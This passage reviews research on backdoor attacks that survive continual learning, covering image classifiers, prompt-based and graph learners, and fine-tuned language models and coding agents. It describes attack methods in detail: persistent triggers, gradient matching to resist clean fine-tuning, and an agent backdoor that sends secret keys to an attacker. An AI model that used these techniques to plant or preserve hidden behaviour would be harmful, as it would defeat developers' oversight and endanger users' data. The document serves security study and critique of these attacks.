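Guo and colleagues attribute the fading to changes in the network's parameters. They measured these changes in a fully connected network with three hidden layers, trained on split MNIST, and repeated each experiment ten times. The average variation between consecutive tasks was 3.93 for EWC and 9.52 for A-GEM (averaged gradient episodic memory), a replay method that stores real examples from earlier tasks. EWC's lower variation is expected because it penalizes changes to parameters that are important for earlier tasks.

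These figures are a rough guide at best. The formula, as Guo and colleagues write it, adds up the changes in a layer before taking the size of the total, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out. The total also includes every parameter, while a backdoor may depend on only a few.

The location of the changes may matter more. The first layer changed most under Learning without Forgetting, with a variation of 7.19, while the third layer changed most under EWC, at 5.63. Early layers detect simple patterns such as a small patch of pixels, so a trigger might last longer under EWC. However, these measurements come from a small network trained on digits, and the backdoors failed in a much larger one trained on photographs.

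Guo and colleagues trained ResNet18 on split CIFAR-10 with A-GEM. After Task 1, they picked the 200 neurons most important to that task, as measured by the diagonal of the Fisher matrix (the measure EWC uses), and another 200 at random. Over the next four tasks, the average variation was 0.05 for the important neurons and 0.36 for the random ones. The paper's appendix gives 0.30 and 0.90 for what looks like the same comparison on an attacked network. The important neurons varied less in both cases, but it is unclear by how much.

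A-GEM has no penalty that would keep these neurons from changing. Guo and colleagues explain the neurons' stability by showing that different tasks rely on mostly different neurons. They measured overlap by dividing the number of neurons two tasks share by the number that at least one of them uses. The highest overlap was 6.4%, between Tasks 4 and 5. Two sets of 200 neurons with that overlap would share about 24. If later tasks mostly use other neurons, training on them should do little to change the ones Task 1 depends on. However, work from 2026 challenges the idea of stable neurons.

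### The blind and latent attacks

Guo and colleagues used these findings to design two attacks that should last longer. Both require an attacker who can do more than add images to a dataset.

In the Blind Task Backdoor, the attacker alters the code that calculates the loss, which a developer might download from a public repository. The attacker never sees the training data. While the victim trains the network, the code adds triggers and false labels to some of the images and minimizes

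$$\ell_{\text{blind}} = L(x, y) + \kappa\, L(x^+, y^+)$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the clean images and their labels, $x^+$ and $y^+$ are the marked images and the attacker's labels, and $\kappa$ sets how much the backdoor counts. A further constraint is meant to keep this loss from rising by more than 5% on any earlier task. Checking that would normally require some data from the earlier tasks, which many continual learners don't keep.

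The blind attack's altered code runs during every task, so no clean tasks follow the poisoning, as was also the case in the sustained attack of 2020. The blind attack's high success rates are therefore not evidence that a backdoor can survive later clean tasks.

The Latent Task Backdoor has to survive later tasks, because the attacker controls training on only one task and the model trains normally on the others. Since the attacker can't observe which neurons will stay stable later, the attack selects them by their importance to the current task instead. It calculates diagonal Fisher values on clean data and takes the top 2% as candidates. It uses 70% of the candidates against regularization-based methods and 90% against replay methods, whose parameters change more.

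The attack adds a fixed value of 0.5 to the weights of the selected neurons and trains the network with the loss

$$\ell_{\text{latent}} = L(x^+, y^+) + \max\big(0,\; L(x, y) - \varepsilon\big)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a tenth of the loss on marked images. When that loss is 1, the clean loss counts only above 0.1, so training concentrates on the backdoor. As the network learns the trigger, $\varepsilon$ shrinks and the clean images count again. The added value of 0.5, which the paper calls small, is ten times the average variation of 0.05 it reports for the stable neurons.

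Guo and colleagues tested whether the choice of neurons matters by repeating the attack with randomly chosen neurons, using A-GEM on split CIFAR-10 with twenty random seeds. The loss on marked images stayed low through all five tasks with the stable neurons, but rose sharply from Task 2 onwards with the random ones. This comparison is better evidence than the measurements of parameter change because only the location of the backdoor differed between the two versions.

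### Success rates

In the main tests, Guo and colleagues put a 4×4-pixel trigger in the bottom right corner of 5% of Task 1's training images. The table gives attack success rates on ResNet18, in percent. XdG (context-dependent gating) switches on a different random set of neurons for each task.

| Learner | Latent, split MNIST | Latent, permuted MNIST | Latent, split CIFAR-10 | Blind, split MNIST | Blind, permuted MNIST | Blind, split CIFAR-10 |
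|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synaptic Intelligence | 93 | 93 | 90 | 99 | 96 | 95 |
| EWC | 91 | 89 | 90 | 96 | 88 | 95 |
| XdG | 93 | 92 | 82 | 99 | 90 | 89 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 91 | 93 | 90 | 96 | 97 | 95 |
| Generative replay | 89 | 91 | 89 | 94 | 95 | 94 |
| A-GEM | 90 | 85 | 93 | 97 | 92 | 92 |

These rates are probably averages over the sequence of tasks, so the rates after the last task may be lower. For example, the 90% for the latent attack under Learning without Forgetting on split CIFAR-10 matches the average that Guo and colleagues report when they compare it with the standard attacks, which averaged about 15 points lower on the same benchmark. A smaller convolutional network gave similar results, with latent attack rates between 84% and 95%.

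The latent attack lowered ResNet18's clean accuracy by about 4% with regularization-based methods and 5% with replay. The replay average includes generative replay on permuted MNIST, which classified only 37% of clean images correctly before the attack and 35% after it. The attack's 91% success rate in that case was therefore measured on a network that had already lost most of what it had learned.

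It is also unclear what the MNIST trigger looks like. Guo and colleagues say that they set its pixels, in the bottom right corner, to 0, but that corner of an MNIST image is already black. If 0 means black, the images with and without the trigger are identical, and a network can't give them different answers. Perhaps Guo and colleagues set the pixels to 0 after rescaling the images, which would make the trigger grey.

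They tried other triggers on split CIFAR-10, using only the latent attack. The dynamic trigger is a 5×5 patch of random pixels in a random position. The physical trigger is an orange ball, which they tested with 200 new photographs of scenes containing it. All figures are percentages, and the two success rates for the dynamic trigger are approximate.

| Trigger | Share of Task 1 poisoned | Learning without Forgetting | Generative replay |
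|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 4×4 patch | 5 | 90 | 89 |
| Random 5×5 patch | 15 | 85 | 87 |
| Orange ball | 10 | 86 | 82 |

The attacker needed more poison for the harder triggers. The ball trigger still worked on most photographs, although its size and position varied. Guo and colleagues expect the blind attack to do at least as well with these triggers but report no results for that combination. The backdoor detectors they tested missed the latent attack.

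In a test on text, Guo and colleagues used the name of a baseball player, "Ray Lankford", as the trigger. They added it to the end of 10% of the hockey sentences in the first of ten tasks and labelled those sentences as baseball. The learner was XdG on top of BERT, a pretrained language model. The attack's success rate averaged 93.4% over the ten tasks and was lowest in the final one, at 85%.

That last figure suggests that even the latent backdoor fades a little. When Guo and colleagues planted it at different points in the digit sequences, its success rate under EWC fell by less than 2 percentage points per later task on split MNIST and less than 1.4 on permuted MNIST. Under A-GEM, it fell by about 0.8 points on both. If the decline stayed steady at 1.4 points per task, a backdoor that starts at 97% would take more than 30 clean tasks to drop to 50%, but the longest sequence in their experiments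 has ten tasks.

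## Attacks on class-incremental, prompt-based and graph learners

The Latent Task Backdoor depends on neurons that later tasks leave mostly unchanged. Class-incremental learners may have few such neurons, and some newer learners store knowledge outside the main network, in small sets of learned vectors or a compressed memory of old data. Three attacks from 2025 and 2026 plant a backdoor in such learners, and each backdoor is tested again after many clean tasks.

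### Unstable neurons in class-incremental learning

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Class-Incremental Learning via Structural Invariant Anchoring* (2026) argues that the most advanced existing attack relies on the neurons critical to a task staying stable during later tasks, and that they do not stay stable in class-incremental learning. This description fits the latent attack by Guo and colleagues.

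The way these learners train makes the claim plausible. Suppose the attacker's label is class $c$ from Task 1. Let $h$ be the activity of the last hidden layer, $v_c$ the weights that turn it into a score for $c$, and $p_c$ the probability the network gives to $c$. Every new image in a later task belongs to some other class, so a training step on it changes $v_c$ by

$$\Delta v_c = -\eta\, p_c\, h$$

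where $\eta$ is the step size. This lowers the score for $c$ on similar images, and the same error also changes the hidden layers. Replay offsets part of the effect by mixing in examples of $c$. In task-incremental learning with separate outputs, $c$ isn't among the options for later images, so its output weights stay as they were.

Some results from graph learners, which classify the nodes of a network such as papers linked by citations, support the same conclusion. In *BadGCL*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) adapted the Latent Task Backdoor to these learners and poisoned only the first of 20 to 35 tasks. After the last task, the attack's success rate was 77% to 85% in the task-incremental setting but only 3% to 6% in the class-incremental one.

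But the attack also roughly halved the class-incremental learners' average clean accuracy, for example from 78% to 39% on CoraFull, a benchmark with 35 two-class tasks. A learner that has forgotten Task 1 rarely gives any Task 1 label, including the attacker's. The low success rates therefore don't show that the important neurons changed while the rest of the learner's memory survived.

### PBTO: one trigger for a whole training run

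The new attack, PBTO, relies on a different kind of stability. According to the PBTO paper, class-incremental models preserve task knowledge in "shallow, structurally invariant subspaces". A layer's activity on an image is a list of numbers, one per neuron, and a subspace is a set of directions in the space of such lists. Suppose a network recognises a curved stroke from the sum of two neurons' activity. If later training raised one neuron's response and lowered the other's by the same amount, any layer that uses their sum would still get the same value.

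Shallow layers, those closest to the input, tend to detect simple features, such as edges, that later tasks also need. This is probably why their subspaces last. Guo and colleagues found that the first layer changed most under Learning without Forgetting, but they measured individual parameters, which can change a lot while the subspace stays the same.

The attacker can't observe the victim's later training, so PBTO simulates it. The attacker trains a surrogate model on a series of proxy tasks and records its parameters $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_K$ along the way. The attacker then looks for one trigger $\delta$ that produces the target label at every recorded point. Written as a formula, this requirement is roughly

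$$\min_{\delta}\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta_k}(x+\delta),\, c\big)$$

where $f_{\theta_k}$ is the surrogate with parameters $\theta_k$. PBTO also anchors the trigger's effect in the shallow layers. A trigger optimized only on the first state might depend on weights that later tasks will change. One that works on all $K$ states can't depend much on anything that changed during the surrogate's training, though the victim's training may take a different course.

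The attacker hides a few manipulated examples in early training data. The attack's final success rate is high on every benchmark, while the success rates of the comparison attacks fall substantially.

The paper's claim that PBTO is the first persistent and targeted backdoor attack in class-incremental learning seems too strong. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Incremental Learning, Incremental Backdoor Threats*, had already studied class-incremental learners that start from a pretrained model containing a backdoor. Their attacker doesn't know the later tasks either. The 2025 attack on prompt-based learners is also targeted and class-incremental, and it usually survives 19 clean tasks.

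A trigger that fools a long series of surrogate models might also fool a victim that never trained on poisoned data. It would then be an adversarial example, and its continued success would not be evidence that the victim remembers the poisoning. Testing the trigger on an unpoisoned learner would show whether this is the case. The researchers who attacked prompt-based learners ran this test and found that some of their own triggers also fooled an unpoisoned learner.

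### Prompts and a malicious supplier

In *Attack on Prompt*, Nguyen, Tran and Ho (2025) attacked six learners built on a large, frozen, pretrained image network. The prompts in these learners are short sets of learned vectors, not text, and are fed into the network along with the image's features. Between tasks, each learner keeps its prompts and a classifier but no old images, which suits a developer who collects private data from many suppliers.

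In L2P, the earliest of these methods, each prompt has a key, which is another learned vector. The frozen network computes a summary $q(x)$ of the image $x$. The learner then compares $q(x)$ with every key and uses the few prompts whose keys are most similar to it. Images of different kinds can therefore use different prompts, which reduces interference between tasks.

The same mechanism can protect a backdoor. Since the network that computes $q$ is frozen, a given triggered image has the same summary after every task. If the trigger moves that summary towards a key that clean images seldom match, clean tasks will rarely train the corresponding prompt. Nguyen and colleagues found this pattern in one learner, where triggered images were most similar to the prompt least similar to clean images. The protection is only partial, because the shared classifier still changes with each task. The black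 edge pixels of MNIST gave an attacker a similar way to exploit EWC.

The attacker supplies the images of one class and knows neither the victim's model nor the other suppliers' data. The poisoned images keep their correct labels. The attacker wants the learner to assign any image containing the trigger, from any task, to the class the attacker supplied.

At most 25 images carry the trigger, which is 0.1% of the whole ImageNet-R dataset (drawings and other renditions of objects) or 0.5% of CUB200 (photographs of birds). They make up a larger share of the poisoned task, about 1% when ImageNet-R is split into ten tasks and 2.5% when CUB200 is split into five. Both datasets have 200 classes, so 25 images make up about a fifth of an average ImageNet-R class and nearly all of an average CUB200 class.

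During training, the trigger changes each pixel by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels. At test time, the attacker triples this change to as much as 48 levels, almost a fifth of the full range. The images a developer could inspect before training are therefore altered much less than those used in the attack.

### Three difficulties for the attacker

Nguyen and colleagues identify three obstacles, which they call transferability, resiliency and authenticity.

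The attacker has images of only one class, but the trigger must transfer to classes the attacker has never seen. The attacker therefore trains a surrogate learner on a public dataset. The trigger only has to change which prompts the learner selects, so Nguyen and colleagues argue that the exact content of the surrogate images matters less. On CUB200, success rates were above 99.9% against four learners, whether the surrogate data came from TinyImageNet or CIFAR-100.

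The surrogate was somewhat similar to the victims, however. It used the same settings as L2P, and five of the six victims shared a type of pretraining. Attacks on the exception, HiDe-Prompt, had lower success rates than attacks on most of the others, but the rates were still at least 93%.

Resiliency means that the backdoor survives later training. The attacker splits the public dataset in two, trains the surrogate's prompts on one half together with images of the target class, and optimizes a first version of the trigger. The attacker then trains the surrogate on the other half. For five or ten rounds after that, the attacker alternates between improving the trigger and training the prompts for another epoch, so that the trigger adapts as the prompts change. PBTO has the same aim but optimizes over a recorded series of models.

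An earlier attack, Narcissus, has no such rounds. It succeeded about 14% of the time against L2P on CUB200, compared with almost 100% for the new attack. The new attack also uses a different loss, so the changing prompts may not account for the whole difference. Running more rounds did not consistently help.

Authenticity is the concern that the trigger might be an adversarial example. Nguyen and colleagues trace this to the usual loss, softmax with cross-entropy. Let $s_j$ be the score of class $j$, and let $y_j$ be 1 for the target class and 0 for the others. The derivatives of the usual loss and of their replacement, binary cross-entropy with a sigmoid $\sigma$, are

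$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{softmax}}}{\partial s_j} = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}} - y_j \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{sigmoid}}}{\partial s_j} = \sigma(s_j) - y_j$$

The softmax derivative for the target class approaches zero only when the target's score far exceeds all the others. Optimizing the trigger with softmax therefore produces a pattern strong enough to make the target outscore the other classes without any poisoning. The sigmoid derivative depends only on the target's score, so once that score is high, the derivative shrinks and further optimization strengthens the trigger less.

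On unpoisoned learners, triggers made with softmax sent between 34% and 97% of images to the target class, while triggers made with the sigmoid loss sent none. The sigmoid attack's success therefore depends on the poison, so its persistence is evidence about the learner's memory.

*Backdoor Attack in Prompt-Based Continual Learning* (Nguyen, Tran and Ho, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that five poisoned images were enough for success rates of about 91% against L2P and a variant of it on ImageNet-R, split into ten tasks. Two images gave rates of 10% to 14%.

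### Success after 20 tasks

The table gives results on ImageNet-R when the attacker's class belongs to Task 1. Figures are percentages measured after the last task and averaged over three runs. The last column is the change in clean accuracy, in percentage points, relative to an unattacked learner.

| Learner | Attack success, 10 tasks | Attack success, 20 tasks | Clean accuracy, 20 tasks | Change due to attack |
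|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 99.6 | 98.2 | 60.5 | −0.8 |
| L2P-PGP | 99.4 | 98.8 | 60.7 | −0.2 |
| DualPrompt | 99.3 | 96.2 | 66.0 | −0.2 |
| DualPrompt-PGP | 99.2 | 97.0 | 66.3 | −0.8 |
| HiDe-Prompt | 94.7 | 93.8 | 70.9 | −0.1 |
| CODA-Prompt | 96.6 | 71.3 | 70.9 | 0.0 |

Clean accuracy hardly changed, and most of the backdoors barely weakened. With L2P trained on ten tasks, the attack success rate was 99.6% when the poison was in Task 1 and 99.9% when it was in Task 10, so nine subsequent clean tasks lowered the rate by about 0.3 points.

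CODA-Prompt is the exception. It uses a weighted sum of all its prompts for each image instead of selecting a few. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that clean prompts therefore keep some influence over a triggered image. With 20 tasks instead of ten, the attack's success rate against CODA-Prompt was 25 points lower, while the learner's clean accuracy was only two points lower.

Earlier studies lack a controlled comparison, but the two PGP variants come close to one. PGP modifies an existing learner to reduce forgetting by restricting the directions in which its prompts can change. With 20 tasks, backdoors succeeded 0.6 and 0.8 percentage points more often with PGP than without it, and with ten tasks they succeeded slightly less often. These differences are too small to support the idea that preventing forgetting preserves backdoors. The test is also weak, because PGP raised clean accuracy by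 less than half a point in the same 20-task runs.

### BadGCL: a trigger made of extra nodes

A graph neural network represents each node by repeatedly mixing in information from its neighbours, a process called message passing. In BadGCL, the attacker attaches a small cluster of artificial nodes to a real node as the trigger. Message passing carries information from the cluster to the real node, and the network assigns that node to the class the attacker chose.

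This attacker is far more powerful than a data supplier. The attacker knows the network and the learning method during Task 1 and can alter the training process, but has no access to later tasks. Li, Zhao and colleagues do not fix a poison rate in their definition of the attack, but require the poisoned share of Task 1's nodes to be much smaller than one.

The attack begins by training the network normally on Task 1. With the parameters held fixed, the attacker then designs the trigger's nodes and connections, and finally trains the network briefly on the poisoned data. The design step tries to make the poison's gradient resemble the gradient of the clean task. Let $q_0$ be the cosine similarity between these two gradients, and $q_1, \dots, q_R$ the poison's similarity to the gradients of random clean subsets. The attacker minimizes

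$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}} = -\log \frac{e^{q_0/\tau}}{\sum_{r=0}^{R} e^{q_r/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between similarities. A second term keeps the trigger's effect on a node similar in direction and size from one message-passing step to the next.

Matching gradients should help because of how the two losses change together. Let $\Phi$ be the loss on triggered nodes minus the loss on clean Task 1 nodes. When later training changes the parameters by a small amount $\Delta\theta$, the gap changes by about

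$$\Delta \Phi \approx (g_{\text{backdoor}} - g_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \Delta\theta$$

If the gradients are nearly equal, the gap hardly changes, so a learner that keeps its clean loss on Task 1 low will also keep the backdoor's loss low. Li, Zhao and colleagues use this argument to derive an upper bound on the backdoor's loss, but the bound grows with the total distance the parameters move, which they assume stays small.

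Another problem with the theory is that the attacker computes the clean gradient after training has minimized the clean loss, when that gradient should be close to zero. Cosine similarity ignores the gradient's length, so the trigger may be matching a direction that is mostly noise. The similarity term still seems to matter in practice, because leaving it out made the backdoor much less persistent on one benchmark. Leaving out the message-passing term lowered final attack success on CoraFull from 99% to 96% in the task-incremental setting and from 99% to 92% in the class-incremental setting.

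*Persistent Backdoor Attacks Under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) also uses gradient matching in P-Trojan, its attack on language models. Li, Zhao and colleagues adapted P-Trojan to graphs, where it was the strongest of the older attacks, with final success rates of 58% to 69% in the class-incremental setting.

The next table gives results on CoraFull after 35 tasks, in percent, for three learners that store their knowledge in different ways.

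| Learner | What it keeps from old tasks | Setting | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, attacked | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDGNNs | Compressed descriptions of nodes and their surroundings | Task-incremental | 92.8 | 92.5 | 99.5 |
| | | Class-incremental | 78.1 | 77.9 | 98.7 |
| CaT-CGL | A condensed summary of each task's graph | Task-incremental | 91.7 | 91.7 | 97.1 |
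| | | Class-incremental | 67.3 | 66.4 | 95.9 |
| SSRM | No old examples; it limits changes in how the network represents nodes | Task-incremental | 87.8 | 86.6 | 97.9 |

Final attack success rates against these learners were at least 94% on all four benchmarks, and average clean accuracy fell by less than three points. Task order made little difference.

The replay memories could hold the backdoor directly. If a poisoned node enters PDGNNs' memory, its compressed description includes the attached trigger, and the learner will train on that description again in every later task. But SSRM stores no nodes and still preserved the backdoor, so a backdoor can persist without a replay memory.

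### Separate parameters for each task

The backdoor was most persistent in TPP, a learner that gives each task its own prompt and never changes the underlying network. After the last task, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time, with no backdoor forgetting, on every benchmark and in both settings. Li, Zhao and colleagues describe the result as almost deterministic. The prompt that learned the trigger is not updated after training on Task 1 ends.

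If later training never touches the relevant parameters, any backdoor that works at the end of Task 1 should last equally well, even one with a crude trigger and none of BadGCL's careful design. TPP's perfect score is therefore evidence about the learner and doesn't support the theory about matching gradients.

In the class-incremental setting, TPP must also identify a node's task before choosing a prompt, which it does by comparing the node with a stored prototype of each task. An attached trigger could in principle disrupt that comparison and make TPP choose a clean prompt, but the attack's perfect success rate suggests that this didn't happen.

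### Where the memory is kept

TPP's backdoor lasts because of where the learner stores it, but storage location alone doesn't explain the results in learners with shared parameters. The mechanisms that prevent forgetting also preserve the backdoor, which Li, Zhao and colleagues call a "persistence paradox". Yet eight older graph attacks failed in the same protected learners. In the task-incremental setting, their success rates fell from near 100% to between 46% and 69%. With two classes per task, a network unaffected by the trigger would score about 50% if the test included nodes of both classes, so some of these backdoors may have vanished.

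Those learners still classified most clean nodes correctly, so they kept much of what they had learned, but their protection against forgetting did not preserve an ordinary backdoor trigger. The comparison is less informative in the class-incremental setting, where the older attacks cut average clean accuracy on a benchmark of Reddit posts from 95% to between 22% and 32%. A little poison in one task seems unlikely to ruin the other 19, so something else may have gone wrong when the attacks were adapted.

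In another test, Li, Zhao and colleagues repeated the poisoned first task in place of a later one, and the backdoor grew stronger. They interpret this to mean that the learner treats the backdoor like any other old knowledge. However, if the repeated data still contained the triggers, the learner was training on the poison again. Repeating the first task with only clean data would distinguish the two explanations.

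The harm a backdoor can do depends on how many inputs it affects as well as how long it lasts. Li, Zhao and colleagues measured attack success only on nodes from the poisoned task. In TPP, a node from another task would normally use that task's own prompt, which was not trained on the trigger, so the backdoor is permanent but probably confined to Task 1. Nguyen and colleagues attacked prompt pools that all tasks share. A trigger planted in a shared pool can redirect images from any class, including classes added after the poisoning, but later training can weaken the backdoor, as it did in CODA-Prompt.

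## Backdoors in language models fine-tuned on one task after another

Cui and colleagues designed P-Trojan for language models. It was the strongest of the older attacks in the BadGCL tests. The attacker plants a backdoor in a model and publishes the model. Users then download it and fine-tune it on clean data for their own tasks, which usually weakens a backdoor. After two rounds of such training, P-Trojan's backdoor still worked at least 99% of the time on three small models. But on one of them, the rate fell to 67% when the last round contained no clean examples of the task the attacker had poisoned.

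In the experiments of Umer and colleagues, the attacker adds poison during the sequence of tasks to make the network fail on a task it learned earlier. The attacker in P-Trojan adds it before the sequence starts and wants lasting control over the model's output. The image experiments closest to P-Trojan are those of Zhong and colleagues and Guo and colleagues, who poisoned the first task and then trained on clean ones.

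### The planted response

The three models are Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA3.2 with 1 billion. The attacker poisons SST-2, a task in which the model labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The trigger is a string of 3 to 15 tokens (words or pieces of words) at the end of the prompt. The attacker wants the model to respond to the trigger with "sorry, I cannot answer that" instead of a label. A model without the backdoor would almost never give this reply to a film review, so ordinary mistakes don't inflate the attack success rate the way they did in the two-class image tasks.

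The attacker uses 2,000 poisoned examples, which make up 40% of the training set, compared with 1% in the attacks on digits. The attacker can use this many because they run the training themselves and don't need to hide the poison.

The user first fine-tunes the model on clean SST-2 data. Cui and colleagues treat this cleanup round as the worst case for the attacker, because the user happens to retrain the model on the task that carries the backdoor. In the second round, the user trains the model on GSM8K (math word problems) and MBPP (short programming exercises). This sequence is short compared with the one in Zhong and colleagues' experiment, which has nine clean tasks.

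### Matching the poison to the clean task

Let $g_c$ be the gradient of the loss on clean prompts and $g_b$ the gradient of the loss on triggered ones. One small training step of size $\eta$ on clean data changes the backdoor's loss by about

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_b \approx -\eta\; g_b \cdot g_c$$

Clean training strengthens the backdoor if the backdoor's gradient points the same way as the clean gradient, but raises the backdoor's loss and weakens it if the two point in opposite directions. P-Trojan, like BadGCL, therefore searches for a trigger whose gradient has a high cosine similarity to the clean one.

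The attacker takes both gradients with respect to the token embeddings, because comparing gradients over billions of parameters is unreliable and takes a lot of computation. These embeddings are the lists of numbers that the model's last layer computes for each token. To find a trigger, the attacker starts from an arbitrary one, estimates which replacement tokens would make the gradients most similar, tries random combinations of them and keeps the best. The attacker then fine-tunes the model on clean and triggered prompts together. If both kinds of prompt push the embeddings in the same direction, later clean training is less likely to undo the association.

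The attacker can match gradients only for a task whose data they have, which here is SST-2. The search therefore doesn't include any mathematics or programming tasks.

### How much of each backdoor survives

Cui and colleagues compared P-Trojan with three other attacks. BadNet uses a fixed string of rare tokens. BadNet-CE optimizes its tokens, but only to make the model more likely to give the attacker's response. BadEdit changes the model's weights directly, without poisoned training data. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

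| Model | Attack | At release | After clean SST-2 | After mathematics and programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | BadNet | 100 | 70 | 10 |
| | BadNet-CE | 100 | 91 | 15 |
| | BadEdit | 69 | 48 | 51 |
| | P-Trojan | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | BadNet | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| | BadNet-CE | 100 | 4 | 17 |
| | BadEdit | 53 | 54 | 52 |
| | P-Trojan | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | BadNet | 87 | 4 | 2 |
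| | BadNet-CE | 100 | 77 | 29 |
| | BadEdit | 49 | 53 | 55 |
| | P-Trojan | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The most useful comparison is with BadNet-CE, which also finds its trigger by search and, like P-Trojan, starts at 100% on every model. It still ends between 15% and 29%, so optimizing the trigger isn't enough to prevent this drop, and the choice of what to optimize seems to matter a great deal.

Cui and colleagues measure persistence as the final success rate divided by the rate at release. By that measure, BadEdit does nearly as well as P-Trojan on the two larger models, but its success rate there is only about 50% throughout. They ran BadEdit in its original setup. If the target in that setup was one of the two sentiment labels, a model with no backdoor would also score about 50%, and BadEdit's persistence score would not show that a backdoor had survived.

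Cui and colleagues do not report testing P-Trojan's trigger on an unpoisoned model, a control that Nguyen and colleagues ran for their attack on prompts. The omission matters less here because BadNet-CE, which searches directly for tokens that produce the attacker's response, is more likely than P-Trojan to find a trigger that works without any poisoning, and its backdoor still faded.

P-Trojan also persisted when the attacker poisoned GSM8K instead of SST-2, when the user continued with a five-class version of the sentiment task, and when the two rounds were reversed. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, the backdoored model solved only 41% of the GSM8K problems after both rounds, compared with 59% for a model without a backdoor. With the rounds reversed, it solved 58%, so the loss may be due more to the order of training than to the backdoor.

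### The part that replay plays

In the main tests, the mathematics and programming round also included 2,000 clean SST-2 examples, at least for the two larger models. This replay of real data made up more than a quarter of the round. When Cui and colleagues repeated the round on Qwen2.5-1.5B without the replayed examples, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 67%, and accuracy on clean SST-2 prompts was 81% instead of 88%. The success rates are all whole percentages, which suggests about 100 test prompts. With that many prompts, the 67% would have a sampling error of about five points, far less than the drop.

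Most of the image experiments lack this kind of controlled comparison. For P-Trojan, the result supports Umer and colleagues' suggestion that protecting old knowledge also protects what the attacker planted, but this doesn't extend to ordinary backdoors. On LLaMA3.2-1B, BadNet-CE fell from 77% to 29% in a round that included replay. Replayed examples carry no trigger, so they can help a backdoor only if clean SST-2 training happens to reinforce it.

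Cui and colleagues also tried FREEZE, which holds part of the model fixed. Without replay, it preserved the backdoor completely, and clean SST-2 accuracy stayed at 95%. But the model solved only 10% of the programming exercises, compared with 46% under ordinary fine-tuning. The backdoor may have survived partly because the model learned so little of the new task.

### What the theory assumes and proves

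Cui and colleagues prove two bounds. Both assume that the losses can't change faster than a fixed rate $\beta$ and that the gradients have a limited size $G$. The model is a standard transformer with linear or softmax activations. With $c$ for the cosine similarity between the clean and backdoor gradients, the bound on the gap between the two losses is

$$|\mathcal{L}_b - \mathcal{L}_c| \le \beta\eta\sqrt{2 - 2c}$$

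Here $\eta$ is the diameter of the embedding space, not a step size. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the similarity was 0.20 for BadNet and 0.60 for P-Trojan, an increase that lowers the bound by only about 29%. The theorem is also incomplete, because gradients describe how a loss changes, not how high it is. If the backdoor's loss were always 1 above the clean loss, the gradients would match and the bound would wrongly put the difference between the losses at zero. The proof is valid only if there is a point where the two losses are equal, which the theorem doesn't list as an assumption. The losses may well be close in practice, since poisoning trains both of them towards zero.

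The other bound concerns later fine-tuning. Suppose that training changes the parameters by at most $\Delta$ and doesn't raise the clean loss on the target task. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_b(\theta + \delta\theta) \le \mathcal{L}_b(\theta) + \frac{\beta}{2}\Delta^2 - \upsilon\,\Delta\, G\, c$$

for some positive constant $\upsilon$. The last term is the benefit of matching gradients, and the squared term is the possible harm from moving far. The bound rules out a weaker backdoor only when $\Delta \le 2\upsilon G c/\beta$. Tripling the similarity triples the distance the user can train before the guarantee runs out, but even perfectly matched gradients don't make it unlimited.

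The derivation also treats the update as a step along the gradient of the clean target task, so it covers the cleanup round and, loosely, a round with replay. It doesn't cover training on mathematics and programming alone. In that case the backdoor weakened. Clean SST-2 accuracy also fell, which suggests that the clean loss rose. The experiments therefore fit the theory reasonably well, but they don't support the broader claim that the backdoor persists whatever the user trains on.

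### Larger models

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests the same kind of threat on models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters that fix software by issuing commands. The trigger is a short code comment. When the backdoored model reads it, the model uploads a file of passwords and keys to the attacker's server. The developer fine-tunes the model on clean examples of successful repairs, then applies reinforcement learning that rewards it for resolving issues.

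Fine-tuning reduced an ordinary backdoor's success rate from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% on the three models, from smallest to largest. Reinforcement learning then barely changed these rates. In a harder test, with the trigger at the first possible position, the rate on the largest model rose from 6% to 12%. Each rate comes from 100 test cases, so the increase could be due to chance, and Zhan and colleagues say it is unresolved whether such increases would recur.

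They also built a more durable version, PersistBD. The trigger stays fixed, and the attacker trains the backdoored model further before release to strengthen the backdoor and bring its gradient closer to that of clean fine-tuning. After both stages of the developer's training, this backdoor succeeded 22%, 76% and 36% of the time. Matching gradients helps in larger models too, but these rates are well below P-Trojan's.

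The result for the largest model calls for some caution. The original model solved 33.7% of the tasks on a standard software benchmark, but the version with the ordinary backdoor solved 6.7% at release. A developer who compared the two would notice that something was wrong, even without the trigger.

Other work has found ordinary backdoors more durable. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes backdoors that resisted supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, especially in the largest models. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) cites backdoors in task instructions that stayed active after fine-tuning on other datasets. How quickly a backdoor fades probably depends on what it makes the model do and how closely the later data resemble the poisoned task.

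It also depends on how the user fine-tunes. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap and popular method, freezes the original weights $W$ and learns a small correction $\Delta W$, which it adds with a scaling factor $s$. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, prove for a linear classifier that the correct label beats the attacker's on a triggered input once

$$s > \frac{\rho_{\text{bd}}}{\rho_{\text{eff}}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{\text{pre}}}{\sigma_\Delta}$$

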